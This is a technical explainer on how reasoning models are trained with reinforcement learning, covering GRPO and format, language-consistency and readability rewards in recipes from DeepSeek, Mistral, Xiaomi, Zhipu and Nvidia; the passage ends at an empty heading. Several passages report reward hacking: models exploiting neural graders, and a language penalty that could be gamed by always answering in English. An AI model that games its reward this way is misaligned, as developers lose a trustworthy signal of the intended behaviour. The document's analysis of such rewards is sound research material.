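# Format, language-consistency and readability rewards in the training of reasoning models

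## How extra rewards enter reasoning training

Some developers add small rewards for format, language consistency and readability when they train a reasoning model, a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Most of the reward in this kind of training depends on whether the final answer is right. The extra rewards are for putting the working between the required tags, keeping it in the language of the question, or writing it so that a person can follow it. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described the problem that led to these rewards. Its newly released model solved hard competition problems, but the working was often difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

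### From a question to an update

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A developer can then train it to imitate worked examples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, treats this supervised fine-tuning as one of two main routes to a reasoning model. When the examples are reasoning traces and prepare the model for reinforcement learning, developers call the stage a cold start.

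The other route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own attempts at a question, without being shown how to reason, and a program checks each final answer and returns a number, the correctness reward. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek's program returns 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For programming problems, it runs the code against hidden tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. It did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because its developers had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such graders, which is known as reward hacking.

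To turn scores into learning, DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method has no fixed pass mark. The model samples a group of *G* responses to the same question, the program assigns them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and each response receives an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards.

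Suppose someone asks in Spanish what 12 times 15 is, and the model writes four responses.

| Response | Language of the trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spanish | 180 | 1 | +1 |
| B | half Spanish, half English | 180 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Spanish | 170 | 0 | −1 |
| D | English | 190 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the values in the last column. The update then pushes up the probability of every token in A and B and pushes down the probability of every token in C and D. How hard it pushes depends on the rest of the group. If only A were right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A would get about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, no response stands out and the correctness reward gives the update no direction. (In that situation even a tiny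 bonus can decide everything, because the division by the standard deviation enlarges it.)

Two further terms in the GRPO objective restrain the update. One caps how much credit the model can gain in a single step by making a response more or less probable, and the other penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. For its first reasoning model, DeepSeek set the weight of this penalty to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty only weakly kept the model to the base model's way of writing. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. GRPO gets its baseline from the group of responses, so it does not need the second network of similar size that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses to estimate the advantage.

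### What the answer check leaves out

Responses A and B get the same correctness reward because they end in the same answer, even though A is tidy Spanish prose and B mixes Spanish and English without paragraph breaks. The advantage applies to the response as a whole, so it is the same for the English and Spanish halves of B. Layout matters only because the program has to find the answer. DeepSeek requires the model to put the answer in a set place, such as a box, and a right answer somewhere else may well be marked wrong.

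This holds for each individual response, but language can still change a great deal over a whole run. If English traces reach the right answer more often than Spanish ones, they receive positive advantages more often, and the model comes to write more English even though the reward has no term for English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of GRPO training in five languages other than English, uses this mechanism to explain why English displaces them. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about traces that switch between Chinese and English in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*.

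### How the problem came to light

DeepSeek ran something close to this experiment at full scale. It reported the result in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The developers skipped the cold start for a model called R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January report, and to 77.9% according to the *Nature* version.

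*DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero's output as "often not suitable for reading" because responses could mix several languages or lack the formatting that highlights the answer for a user. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero occasionally combined English and Chinese in one trace. They link this to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages, though the supplement offers that only as a possible cause. Their results on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, are consistent with the complaint about formatting: R1-Zero scored 46.6% and its successor R1 scored 83.3%. R1 had gone through so much other training that the gap can't be credited to any one reward.

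R1-Zero was trained with a format reward as well as a correctness reward. Guo and colleagues write at the start of their paper that the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, but their methods section also lists an equally weighted reward for enclosing the reasoning in tags. Neither reward covered language or readability.

The claim that R1-Zero mixed languages more than R1 rests so far on DeepSeek's own description, and an outside count found the opposite on Chinese problems. Li and colleagues gave several models the 500 competition problems of the MATH500 benchmark, in Chinese and in English, and looked for switches of language. On the Chinese problems, 10.9% of R1-Zero's responses contained a switch, against 27.1% for R1, which DeepSeek had trained with a language reward to prevent mixing. Neither model switched on the English problems. Li and colleagues suspect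 that their decoding method explains the results. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled with some randomness because it had found that greedy decoding produced more repetition and unstable scores. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

For R1, DeepSeek added a cold start with thousands of readable reasoning traces and a language-consistency reward, which it said slightly reduced performance. Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full configuration. Other groups have therefore had to study such rewards on models they could train themselves, usually much smaller ones.

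### Three auxiliary rewards and one response

An auxiliary reward is any reward that a developer adds to the correctness reward. Response B from the table shows how the three main kinds differ. The model writes "12 por 10 son 120, then 12 times 5 is 60, suma 180, 180, 180" between opening and closing reasoning tags, then puts 180 in an answer box.

A format reward checks whether a response uses the required tags or answer box. B passes, but it would fail without the closing tag, whether or not its answer was correct.

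A language-consistency reward encourages the model to write in the target language, which is usually the language of the question and here is Spanish. Excluding numerals, B has six words, three of them Spanish (*por*, *son*, *suma*) and three English. DeepSeek's reward is the share of words in the target language, so B would receive 0.5, while an all-or-nothing rule would give it zero.

A readability reward is harder to define. It might penalize repetition, or it might use a second model to grade how easy the trace is to follow. B would probably lose marks either way, because it states the result three times and never explains why 12 times 15 splits into those two products. A trace entirely in Spanish could have the same faults.

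All of these enter the procedure at *r*ᵢ, before GRPO takes the average, and are usually added to the correctness reward. A and B are both right, so they tied when only the answer counted, but A now gets the higher advantage because it is in Spanish throughout. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

### Mixing and drift

Language mixing is switching between languages within one trace. Language drift is a shift during training of whole traces from the target language to one the model reasons better in. Writers often use "mixing" for both, though the two can look quite different in the data.

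QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, mixes Chinese and English in its reasoning. Li and colleagues found Chinese traces that switched to English for "Pythagorean identity" or "wait a minute", and an English trace with the Chinese word for "similar" before "triangles". On Chinese problems, 77.4% of its responses contained at least one switch, and it switched about seven times per problem on average. Only 4.28% of the tokens were in a language other than the question's.

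The clearest case of drift is a run in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on grade-school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian. Between roughly steps 100 and 250, the Ukrainian in its traces gave way to English. On the test problems, the share of Ukrainian words fell from about 83% before training to 0.3% after it, while accuracy rose from about 54% to 70.9%. The researchers call this pattern Cross-lingual Collapse. By the end, the model hardly mixed the two languages and reasoned in English about questions in Ukrainian.

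Counting switches would miss the Ukrainian case almost entirely, while measuring the share of words in another language would barely detect QwQ's habit. This difference between the measures may help explain the puzzling comparison of R1-Zero with R1. R1-Zero switched far less often (0.21 times per Chinese problem, against 4.39 for R1), but a larger fraction of its tokens was in the other language (0.82% against 0.38%). These figures would fit R1-Zero writing a few responses largely in English and R1 scattering single English words across many, but averages alone cannot confirm this.

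The sources use these terms loosely. Under the heading of language mixing, Guo and colleagues warn that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. That is a whole trace in the wrong language, which is what drift produces, although DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used only Chinese and English questions and so could not have shown traces in a third language drifting. Li and colleagues describe a borderline case, in which traces switch to English when the model gets stuck and then stay in English. They count this as one switch, even though English makes up most of the words in the trace.

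A Ukrainian reader can cope with an occasional English term in a reasoning trace, but a trace entirely in English is useless to someone who does not read English. A reward proportional to the share of target-language words reflects this difference by deducting a few hundredths for the occasional terms and nearly the whole reward for the English trace.

### What "cost in accuracy" can mean

When researchers write that consistency costs accuracy, they may have any of three comparisons in mind.

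The most direct way to measure an auxiliary reward's effect on performance is to compare two training runs with the same model, data and number of steps, one with the reward and one without. DeepSeek did this with a 7-billion-parameter model over about 5,000 steps. According to the supplement, the run with the reward had comparable scores in mathematics and slightly lower scores in coding. Such a drop can be attributed to the reward itself, at least for that model and length of training.

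Some figures instead compare accuracy across languages. A model may score lower when it works in the target language than in English, and *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that English accuracy stayed noticeably higher than target-language accuracy after training. This gap gives some idea of how much accuracy a model could gain by drifting into English, but because it exists with or without a language reward, it is a poor estimate of how much the reward lowers accuracy.

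An extra reward can also slow learning. In the Ukrainian experiment, a language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the collapse, but accuracy rose less than it did without the reward. With more training, accuracy might catch up or it might stay lower, and a single score from the last step isn't enough to tell which.

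## What developers report rewarding and what they say it costs

DeepSeek wrote in January 2025 that its language reward slightly lowered performance. Xiaomi later reported in *MiMo* (2025) that a penalty for language mixing had not fully worked on a 7-billion-parameter model. In June, Mistral described a language reward different from DeepSeek's in *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on its first reasoning models, and wrote that the models maintained their performance.

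Developers' reports are the best source for reward formulas and weights, since developers know what they rewarded, but they are much weaker evidence of how the rewards affected performance. DeepSeek compared training runs with and without its language-consistency reward, but Mistral and Xiaomi published no such comparison.

Two other developers report penalizing language mixing. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes a corrective stage near the end of training, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, describes giving mixed-language responses a very low score.

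| Recipe | What the developer scores | Detector | Weight | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, format | Reasoning tags | Rule-based checker | Same as correctness | None |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, language | Share of trace in target language | Word count | 0 to 1, no coefficient | "Slight" loss of performance |
| *Magistral*, format | Tags, answer box or code block | Rules | 0.1 for a pass; a failure makes the whole reward 0 | None |
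| *Magistral*, language | Same language in question, trace and answer | fastText classifier | 0.1 | None; "maintaining performance" |
| *MiMo*, language | Mixing within a response | Chinese characters easy to find, English words hard | Undisclosed | No accuracy figure; risk of reward hacking |
| *GLM-4.5*, faults | Mixing, repetition, format mistakes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| *GLM-4.5*, tool calls | Correct form of each call | Rules | A malformed call makes the whole reward 0 | None |
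| *Nemotron-Cascade*, language | Non-English tokens after an English prompt | Token check | Lowest score in the batch minus 10 | None given with the rule |

### Format as a bonus and as a condition

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek wrote a prompt template that told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The developers limited their instructions to this structure because they wanted to watch the model's reasoning develop without steering its content. A format checker then looked for the reasoning tags. Guo and colleagues place it beside the answer matcher and the code executor, in the part of the training system that computes rule-based rewards. The scores simply add up:

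$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

DeepSeek weights the accuracy and format rewards equally but does not state how large the reward for correct formatting is. If it is 1, the same as for a right answer, then a wrong answer between correct tags gets the same total reward as a right answer with a missing closing tag, provided the checking program can still find the right answer.

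Mistral made correct formatting a condition for receiving any reward. A response must begin with the opening reasoning tag and contain exactly one pair of opening and closing tags. After the reasoning, a mathematics response must give its final answer in a box, and a programming response must contain at least one code block labelled with its programming language. A response that breaks any of these rules gets 0 without having its answer checked. A response that follows them gets 0.1, plus another 0.9 if it is correct. Code counts as correct if it passes 20 randomly chosen tests, which are the same for every response in the group.

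With Mistral's other two terms included, the reward for a response that passes the format check is

$$R = 0.1 + 0.9\,c + 0.1\,\ell + R_{\text{length}}$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and ℓ is 1 if the language matches, and both are otherwise 0. The last term is a penalty for responses that come close to the maximum length. It starts at zero, falls in a straight line once the response passes a threshold, and stops at −0.1. Leaving length aside, a correct response in the right language earns 1.1, a correct response in the wrong language earns 1.0, and a wrong answer can earn at most 0.2.

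If a response solves the problem but omits the closing tag, DeepSeek's summed reward can still give it credit for the right answer, while Mistral's format condition gives it zero, as it would a nonsensical response. Mistral's rule is harsher early in training, when the model may not yet have learned the format, but it prevents the model from trading formatting against correctness.

Zhipu went further in the same direction when it trained GLM-4.5 to use tools such as web search. For single calls, the reward is 1 if the call is correctly formatted and matches the reference call in its name, parameters and every field, and 0 otherwise. For tasks with many steps, the model gets the reward only if every call is correctly formatted and the task succeeds. In training on web search and coding, a malformed call ends the attempt with a reward of 0. None of these rules gives a separate reward for format.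 Zhipu writes that the strict rule for single calls made the model more usable and robust, but gives no comparison with a looser rule.

Xiaomi used no format reward for its MiMo models, but they learned the format anyway. In the first steps of reinforcement learning from the base model, the developers saw the model mainly learning to put its answers in the box that the checking program reads. This would be expected if the program marks answers outside the box as wrong, because the correctness reward would then also reward the right format.

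The company also tested whether teaching the format before reinforcement learning would help. It lightly fine-tuned the base model on supervised examples of the expected answer format, then started reinforcement learning. This model began ahead of the one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, but fell behind it after about 500 steps. A third model, with much heavier fine-tuning on about 500,000 examples, did better than both. The experiment tested supervised examples, so it doesn't show how much a format reward would have helped or hurt. It does suggest that not knowing the answer format was a small and temporary handicap.

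### How the language rewards work

DeepSeek introduced its language reward in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, after the cold start. It counts words in the trace:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The description does not explain how the program decides which language a word belongs to, which matters for names, symbols and technical terms. DeepSeek adds the result directly to the final reward, on reasoning questions and on ordinary requests alike. Read literally, that makes it a large reward. A trace entirely in the target language earns 1, as much as a correct answer, whereas Mistral's language bonus is a ninth of what it pays for correctness. (The nominal weights do not settle how strongly each reward pulls on the model, because GRPO looks only at differences within a group.)

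In R1's second reinforcement learning stage, the total has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

In this stage, DeepSeek used a rule-based reward for accuracy and format, and a second reward that combined a format term with scores from neural models that grade helpfulness and safety on ordinary requests. It also kept the language-consistency reward because it had observed frequent language mixing in this stage, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. The helpfulness grader looks only at the final summary, so it does not reward keeping the trace in one language. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference graders only for the last 400 because the model learned to exploit them in longer runs.

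Mistral wanted its models to reason in the user's language. In early experiments without a language rule, responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers found these responses coherent but thought users would not want them. To compute the reward, they strip mathematical notation and code blocks from the question, the trace and the answer, then use fastText, a small and fast classifier, to identify the language of each. If all three get the same label, the response earns the extra 0.1.

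A language-consistency reward needs questions in more than one language, because English questions alone could only train the model to write English. Mistral therefore translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so when the question is in Spanish, a Spanish response scores 0.1 more than an equally correct English one. That difference is the same however rare Spanish questions are, even though a model that always wrote English would lose very little reward over the whole training set.

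In its system prompt, a text placed before every problem, Mistral also told the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task. The developers found training quite sensitive to the wording of this prompt. They report that one line, which invited the model to be as casual and as long as it wanted, made its output more varied and so helped it explore. Any success in keeping to one language therefore comes from the reward, the translated problems and the instruction together, and Mistral did not separate their effects.

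Mistral reports that these changes were enough for the model to follow the user's language with minimal switching, even in languages outside the six. The developers checked this by talking to Magistral Medium, the larger of their two models, in several languages. They don't report how often it switched before or after the reward, so the result can't be compared with the counts that Li and colleagues made for R1.

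Nvidia's penalty works on a different scale because the rest of the reward in that stage comes from a 72-billion-parameter reward model rather than from checking answers. The model scores how well people would be expected to like each response. These scores have no upper or lower limit, so a fixed deduction might be too small to matter. Nvidia therefore gives any mixed-language response the lowest score in the batch minus 10. The rule applies when the prompt is entirely in English and either the trace or the summary contains non-English tokens. It does not apply to prompts in Spanish or Chinese.

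A penalty this large also changes the advantages of the other responses in the group. Suppose four responses would score 2, 3, 4 and 3 without a penalty, and the last one mixes languages. Under the standard GRPO formula, the response that scored 2 would have an advantage of −1.41 and be discouraged. If the lowest score in the batch is −1, the penalty gives the mixed response −11 and lowers the group's average to −0.5. The response that scored 2 then has an advantage of +0.41, so the update makes it more likely even though it is the worst of the three English responses. The gap in advantage between the best and worst of those three also shrinks, from 2.83 to 0.33. A severe penalty on mixing therefore weakens the training signal from other differences between responses in the group, which matters little if mixing is rare and a good deal if it is common.

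### Why Xiaomi's penalty fell short

Xiaomi saw language mixing when it trained its base model directly with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had with R1-Zero. It added a penalty for mixing to the reward function but found the penalty hard to design. A program can easily detect Chinese characters in an English response, but detecting unwanted English in a Chinese response is much harder because equations and code contain English words anyway. For example, a Chinese solution to a geometry problem will often contain "sin" and "cos", and a Chinese explanation of a program has to name its functions.

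Xiaomi reports that the penalty did not fully stop language mixing and created an incentive for reward hacking. Its example is a model that always answers in English, whatever the language of the question. This would avoid the penalty, because an English response with no Chinese characters is always safe, while a Chinese response may trigger the penalty by including an English word that belongs there. The reward then favours English even for questions asked in Chinese, so suppressing language mixing produces language drift. Xiaomi calls this a risk but does not make clear whether its developers saw the model do it or only realized that it could.

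Xiaomi does not publish the language penalty's formula or weight, or accuracy scores with and without it. It seems to have left the penalty out of the final recipe, because its description of the training data says it used only accuracy rewards, with no extra terms such as a format reward or a length penalty. However, it never explicitly says that it dropped the language penalty. For the model that began with supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi dealt with language mixing earlier, by removing mixed-language examples from the fine-tuning data.

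This is the clearest dissent among the developers, but it doesn't apply to all language rewards. Xiaomi's hack works because its design penalizes only mixing within the response and ignores the language of the question. Under DeepSeek's formula, an English trace would score close to zero on a Chinese question if Chinese is the target language. Under Mistral's, the three labels would not agree and the model would lose the bonus. Mistral also removes mathematical notation and code before classifying the text, which addresses the difficulty Xiaomi describes. Stray English words in ordinary sentences would remain, but a few of them would probably not change the label of a long Chinese trace. Xiaomi did not report trying either design, so it is unknown whether they would have worked on its model.

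### What the developers say about accuracy

DeepSeek describes the drawback most plainly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its language-consistency reward causes "a slight degradation in the model's performance", but defends the reward on the grounds that people prefer the result and find it more readable. The same phrase appears in the first version of the report. The revised version bases the claim on DeepSeek's comparison of training runs with and without the reward.

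DeepSeek accepted this loss, but R1 still sometimes mixed languages. The press release for the peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, carried by Nature Asia (2025), listed this among the model's limits, along with its optimization for only Chinese and English.

Mistral claims that its changes maintained performance on reasoning tasks, which seems to contradict DeepSeek. The closest thing to a test of this claim is Magistral Medium's scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Mistral translated the problems from English into six languages, and the model reasoned and answered in the language of each version.

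| Language | Score | Points below English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6% | |
| Spanish | 69.3% | 4.3 |
| French | 68.5% | 5.1 |
| German | 66.8% | 6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7% | 6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0% | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7% | 9.9 |

Mistral puts the gaps at one to three questions on the actual exam. The developers suggest that the model may score lower because they constrained the language of its reasoning. They add that the base model, Mistral Medium 3, shows a roughly similar drop.

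The last column shows how far each language's score is from the English score for the same trained model, so it can't show how much the language reward lowered scores overall. If the reward had lowered every score by two points, including English, the gaps would be the same. Mistral does not report training a second model without the reward for comparison. Its published experiments vary whether the model trains on mathematics, code or both, whether it learns from a larger model's traces, the batch size and how the advantage is normalized.

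The gaps also have other possible causes. The six languages together made up only a tenth of the training problems, so each had far fewer than English. A translated problem may be slightly harder to understand than the original. And a model trained on much more English text may have learned more mathematics in English. This last explanation would also account for the gap in the base model, before any training with a language reward.

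The comparison with the base model is compatible with training having either narrowed or widened the gap between English and the other languages, because Mistral does not give the base model's scores in the six languages or say whether "similar" refers to percentage points or proportions. The base model, Mistral Medium 3, scored 26.8% in English. If it also lost 4.3 to 9.9 points in other languages, it lost about 16% to 37% of its English score, compared with about 6% to 13% for Magistral Medium, so training narrowed the gap in relative terms. If the two models instead lost similar proportions, the base model's gap was only about 2 to 4 points, and training widened the gap in points.

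*Magistral* also compares Magistral Medium with R1-Zero, since neither had a cold start. Magistral Medium was trained with a language reward and scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, while R1-Zero was trained without one and scored 71.0% in the original report. But the two companies trained on different problems and began with different base models, which scored 26.8% (Mistral's) and 15.6% (DeepSeek's). The comparison shows that a model can reach a high score with a language reward, but not what Magistral Medium would have scored without it.

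So the two companies may not disagree. "Slight degradation" and "maintaining performance" could describe the same small loss, since the first was measured against a run without the reward and the second was not. Mistral's reward was also much smaller relative to its reward for correctness, and a trace with a few foreign words earned as much as a perfectly consistent one if the classifier gave both the same label. A weaker incentive might well reduce performance less, but the companies differ in too many other ways to tell from their reports whether it did.

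### Practice in late 2025 and 2026

Later reports treat language mixing more as a rare fault to clean up than as a central problem of reasoning training. In August 2025, Zhipu reported that penalties for mixing, repetition and format mistakes worked in general training but were inefficient, because the faults often appeared in less than 1% of outputs. It therefore collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger the faults and trained on those in a separate stage, which it calls "Pathology RL".

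The arithmetic of GRPO supports Zhipu's reasoning. If 1% of responses have a fault and each group has 16 responses, as at DeepSeek, only about 15% of groups would contain a faulty response. The penalty would make no difference in the other 85%, because none of their responses would have the fault. On prompts where 30% of responses have the fault, more than 99% of groups would contain at least one faulty response, so the model could learn from the penalty in nearly every group.

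Zhipu reports that the extra stage further lowered the remaining error rates, but it does not disclose the rates before or after, how it detects mixing, or how large the penalties are. Its figure of less than 1% is not comparable with the much higher share of responses that Li and colleagues found switching languages when R1 worked on Chinese problems, because Zhipu's figure covers outputs in general and Zhipu does not define mixing.

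Zhipu wrote less about language in *GLM-5* (February 2026). In its reasoning training on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, judge models or other evaluation systems give each attempt a binary reward for its outcome. The paper lists no language term for this stage. The general training that follows aims to reduce "language disfluencies", along with factual mistakes, faulty logic and failures to follow instructions. Zhipu scores these errors with a combination of fixed rules, trained reward models and language models that write evaluations. It doesn't disclose which of them handles disfluency, whether mixing languages counts as disfluency, or how much weight disfluency carries. The company also uses responses written by human experts as examples of style, because it found that training only on model output led to wordy and formulaic writing.

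*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also says little on the subject. It describes training specialist models for different domains, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by GRPO, with settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier work. It mentions domain-specific reward signals without listing them, so a language reward could be among them. The auxiliary reward it does describe is for length. DeepSeek trained the specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties, and uses the reasoning tags to mark off the modes. Length was already a concern in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where the company conceded that its model typically needed more tokens than Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro to produce output of the same quality.

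Developers may still be rewarding consistent language. DeepSeek and Zhipu both published methods against language mixing in 2025, and neither says in these accounts that it has abandoned them. But developers now publish less of the detail an outsider would need to copy the reward or estimate its drawbacks. DeepSeek's formula and Mistral's bonus of 0.1, both from 2025, are still the most fully specified language rewards in any of these recipes.

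Both companies have also added a kind of training that could affect language without any explicit reward for it. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own response and a teacher model provides the correction. DeepSeek used this method to replace the stage in which it had previously mixed several kinds of reinforcement learning. Zhipu uses it as the final stage for GLM-5, with the finished models from earlier stages as teachers, to recover skills that the model lost along the way. In Zhipu's version, the advantage of each token depends on how probable the teacher and the model being trained consider it:

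$$A_t = \log \frac{\text{teacher's probability of token } t}{\text{model's probability of token } t}$$

Ordinary GRPO gives the English and Spanish halves of a mixed response the same advantage, but this stage gives each token its own. If the model switches from Spanish to English where the teacher would very probably have continued in Spanish, the first English token gets a strongly negative advantage. If the teacher also tends to switch at that point, the model would learn to do the same. Zhipu does not report measuring how this stage affects language.

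## How language is scored and combined with correctness

DeepSeek's language reward counts words, while Mistral's uses a classifier to identify the language of a whole text, so the two can score the same trace quite differently. What the model learns also depends on how the developer combines the language score with the correctness reward, and on how GRPO transforms the total before updating the model.

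### One trace under five detectors

Suppose someone asks a question in Ukrainian and the model writes a trace of 200 words, 190 of them Ukrainian and 10 English.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of words in the target language | 0.95 |
| Classifier on the whole text | Probably "Ukrainian", so a full pass |
| Classifier on each line | Between about 0.66 and 1, depending on layout |
| Strict rule against foreign words | Fail |
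| Mixing entropy, counted over words | 0.29 bits |

To compute the share of words, a program must decide which language each word belongs to. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* uses script ranges, the blocks of character codes reserved for each writing system. Its program deletes formulas, splits the remaining text into words, and checks whether all the characters in a word are Cyrillic, Latin, Korean and so on. This detects English words in a Ukrainian trace, but a Spanish trace with 10 English words would get a perfect score because both languages use the Latin alphabet. Mistral could not have relied on script ranges, since four of the six languages it translated problems into also use the Latin alphabet.

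Developers also count different units. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a model built mainly for Arabic, describes a penalty that grows with the share of letters in the wrong script, so a long English term is penalized more than a short one. The penalty applies only to the answer, and the trace can be in any language. *FEVO* (2025), a paper on training a model for financial reasoning, describes a penalty of 0.5 that applies unless either Chinese or English makes up a set share of the response's tokens. This rule ignores the language of the question, so, as in Xiaomi's design, a model could avoid the penalty by always answering in English.

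A classifier picks the most likely language for a whole text, so ten stray English words in a 200-word trace are unlikely to change its choice. If they don't, it treats the trace the same as one with no English. A strict rule such as Nvidia's is too harsh on small lapses, because it treats one foreign word the same as a hundred.

Classifying line by line is a compromise. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a trace by the share of its lines that are in the target language, excluding lines that contain only mathematics. If the ten English words are scattered through long Ukrainian lines, every line probably passes and the trace scores 1. If they fill one line out of 20, it scores 0.95. If each is a heading on its own line and the other 19 lines are in Ukrainian, it scores about 0.66.

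Entropy measures how evenly a text is divided among languages. If *p*ₖ is the share of language *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits. An even split between two languages gives 1 bit, the maximum for two languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to study finished models. It computes entropy from the language label that fastText gives each line, so the 0.29 figure applies only to a version that counts words. It labels lines "unknown" when fastText's confidence is below 0.5; these are mostly symbols or lines that mix languages.

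Entropy would make a poor reward by itself because it can't detect that a model has drifted into the wrong language. A trace entirely in English has an entropy of zero, and so does one entirely in Ukrainian. The order of averaging also matters. Wang, Lange and colleagues describe averaging the language shares over a whole dataset and then taking the entropy of that average. If half the traces were entirely French and half entirely English, the result would be 1 bit even though no trace mixed the two.

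### Formulas, code and technical terms

All of these detectors have the problem Xiaomi reported: formulas and code contain English words regardless of the target language. Technical terms with no common equivalent in that language add to the problem.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* shows how large this effect can be even after formulas are removed. After training on Chinese arithmetic problems, Qwen-2.5-1.5B Instruct wrote 7.0% English words on similar test problems but 19.5% on the harder MATH500 problems. The gap was almost the same before training (7.9% and 20.2%), so reinforcement learning did not cause it. Some of it may be real language mixing, since a model might switch more on hard problems, but names and notation probably account for much of it.

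The study traces leftover English to a few habits. In one Korean solution about the cost of a lemon tree, the sentences are Korean but the headings are English, such as "Annual Revenue" and "Time to Break Even". In a Chinese solution about the shortest route between four points, the only text in Latin letters is the labels A, B, C and D and the name of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding such routes. A word counter can deduct points for both, although readers might reasonably want the Korean solution's headings translated but would hardly want Dijkstra's name removed. Models can avoid most of this English on simple problems. On Ukrainian arithmetic, only 0.5% of the words the same Qwen model wrote were English.

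Other developers, much like Mistral, exclude the text that causes this problem from scoring. Wang, Liu and colleagues delete mathematical content, and *Jais 3* waives the penalty for code and structured output. Any foreign words in those parts therefore go unscored.

If the reward is the share of words in the target language, a model can raise it by padding. Adding 200 words of empty Ukrainian to the 200-word trace would raise its score from 0.95 to 0.975, even though the ten English words would remain. *Jais 3* uses separate penalties for padding and repetition.

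### When leaving the target language pays

The weights determine how much accuracy a model must gain before a change of language raises its expected reward. Suppose a correct answer is worth *w*, staying in the target language is worth *b*, and leaving it raises the chance of a correct answer by Δ. Leaving pays when

$$w\,\Delta > b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \Delta > \frac{b}{w}$$

The thresholds that follow are calculations from reward weights, not results of training.

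Under *Magistral*'s weights, a correct answer adds 0.9 and language consistency adds 0.1. Switching to English increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points. If correctness and language each had a weight of 0.5, switching would never increase the expected reward. Even a model that always failed in Ukrainian and always succeeded in English would earn the same reward in either language.

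Under a word-share reward like DeepSeek's, with a correct answer worth 1, a trace entirely in English instead of the target language loses 1, so a complete switch never increases the expected total reward. Mixing in 5% foreign words loses only 0.05, so it increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives the word share half that weight. If a correct answer is also worth 1 there, the thresholds fall to 50 percentage points for a complete switch and 2.5 for 5% foreign words.

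Mistral's classifier would probably overlook the same 5%, so under its reward a little mixing pays whenever it helps at all.

Known accuracy differences help show whether 11 points is a high bar. Magistral Medium's widest gap, between Chinese and English, was 9.9 points, so the gain from reasoning in English would fall slightly short even if it closed the whole gap. In the Ukrainian run that collapsed into English, accuracy rose by about 17 points. If the change of language produced all of that gain, Mistral's bonus would have been too small to offset it, but a weight of 0.5 would have been more than enough. Both comparisons are rough, because better arithmetic may explain some of the Ukrainian gain, and English reasoning may be worse on a Chinese question than on an English one.

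Whether a fixed language bonus keeps a model reasoning in the target language depends on how much accuracy the model would gain on each question by switching. A model that already solves a problem 95% of the time in Ukrainian can gain at most 5 percentage points, so a modest bonus could be enough to keep it in Ukrainian. On a problem it solves 30% of the time, switching might add 20 points, and the same bonus could be too small.

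### Adding, gating and multiplying

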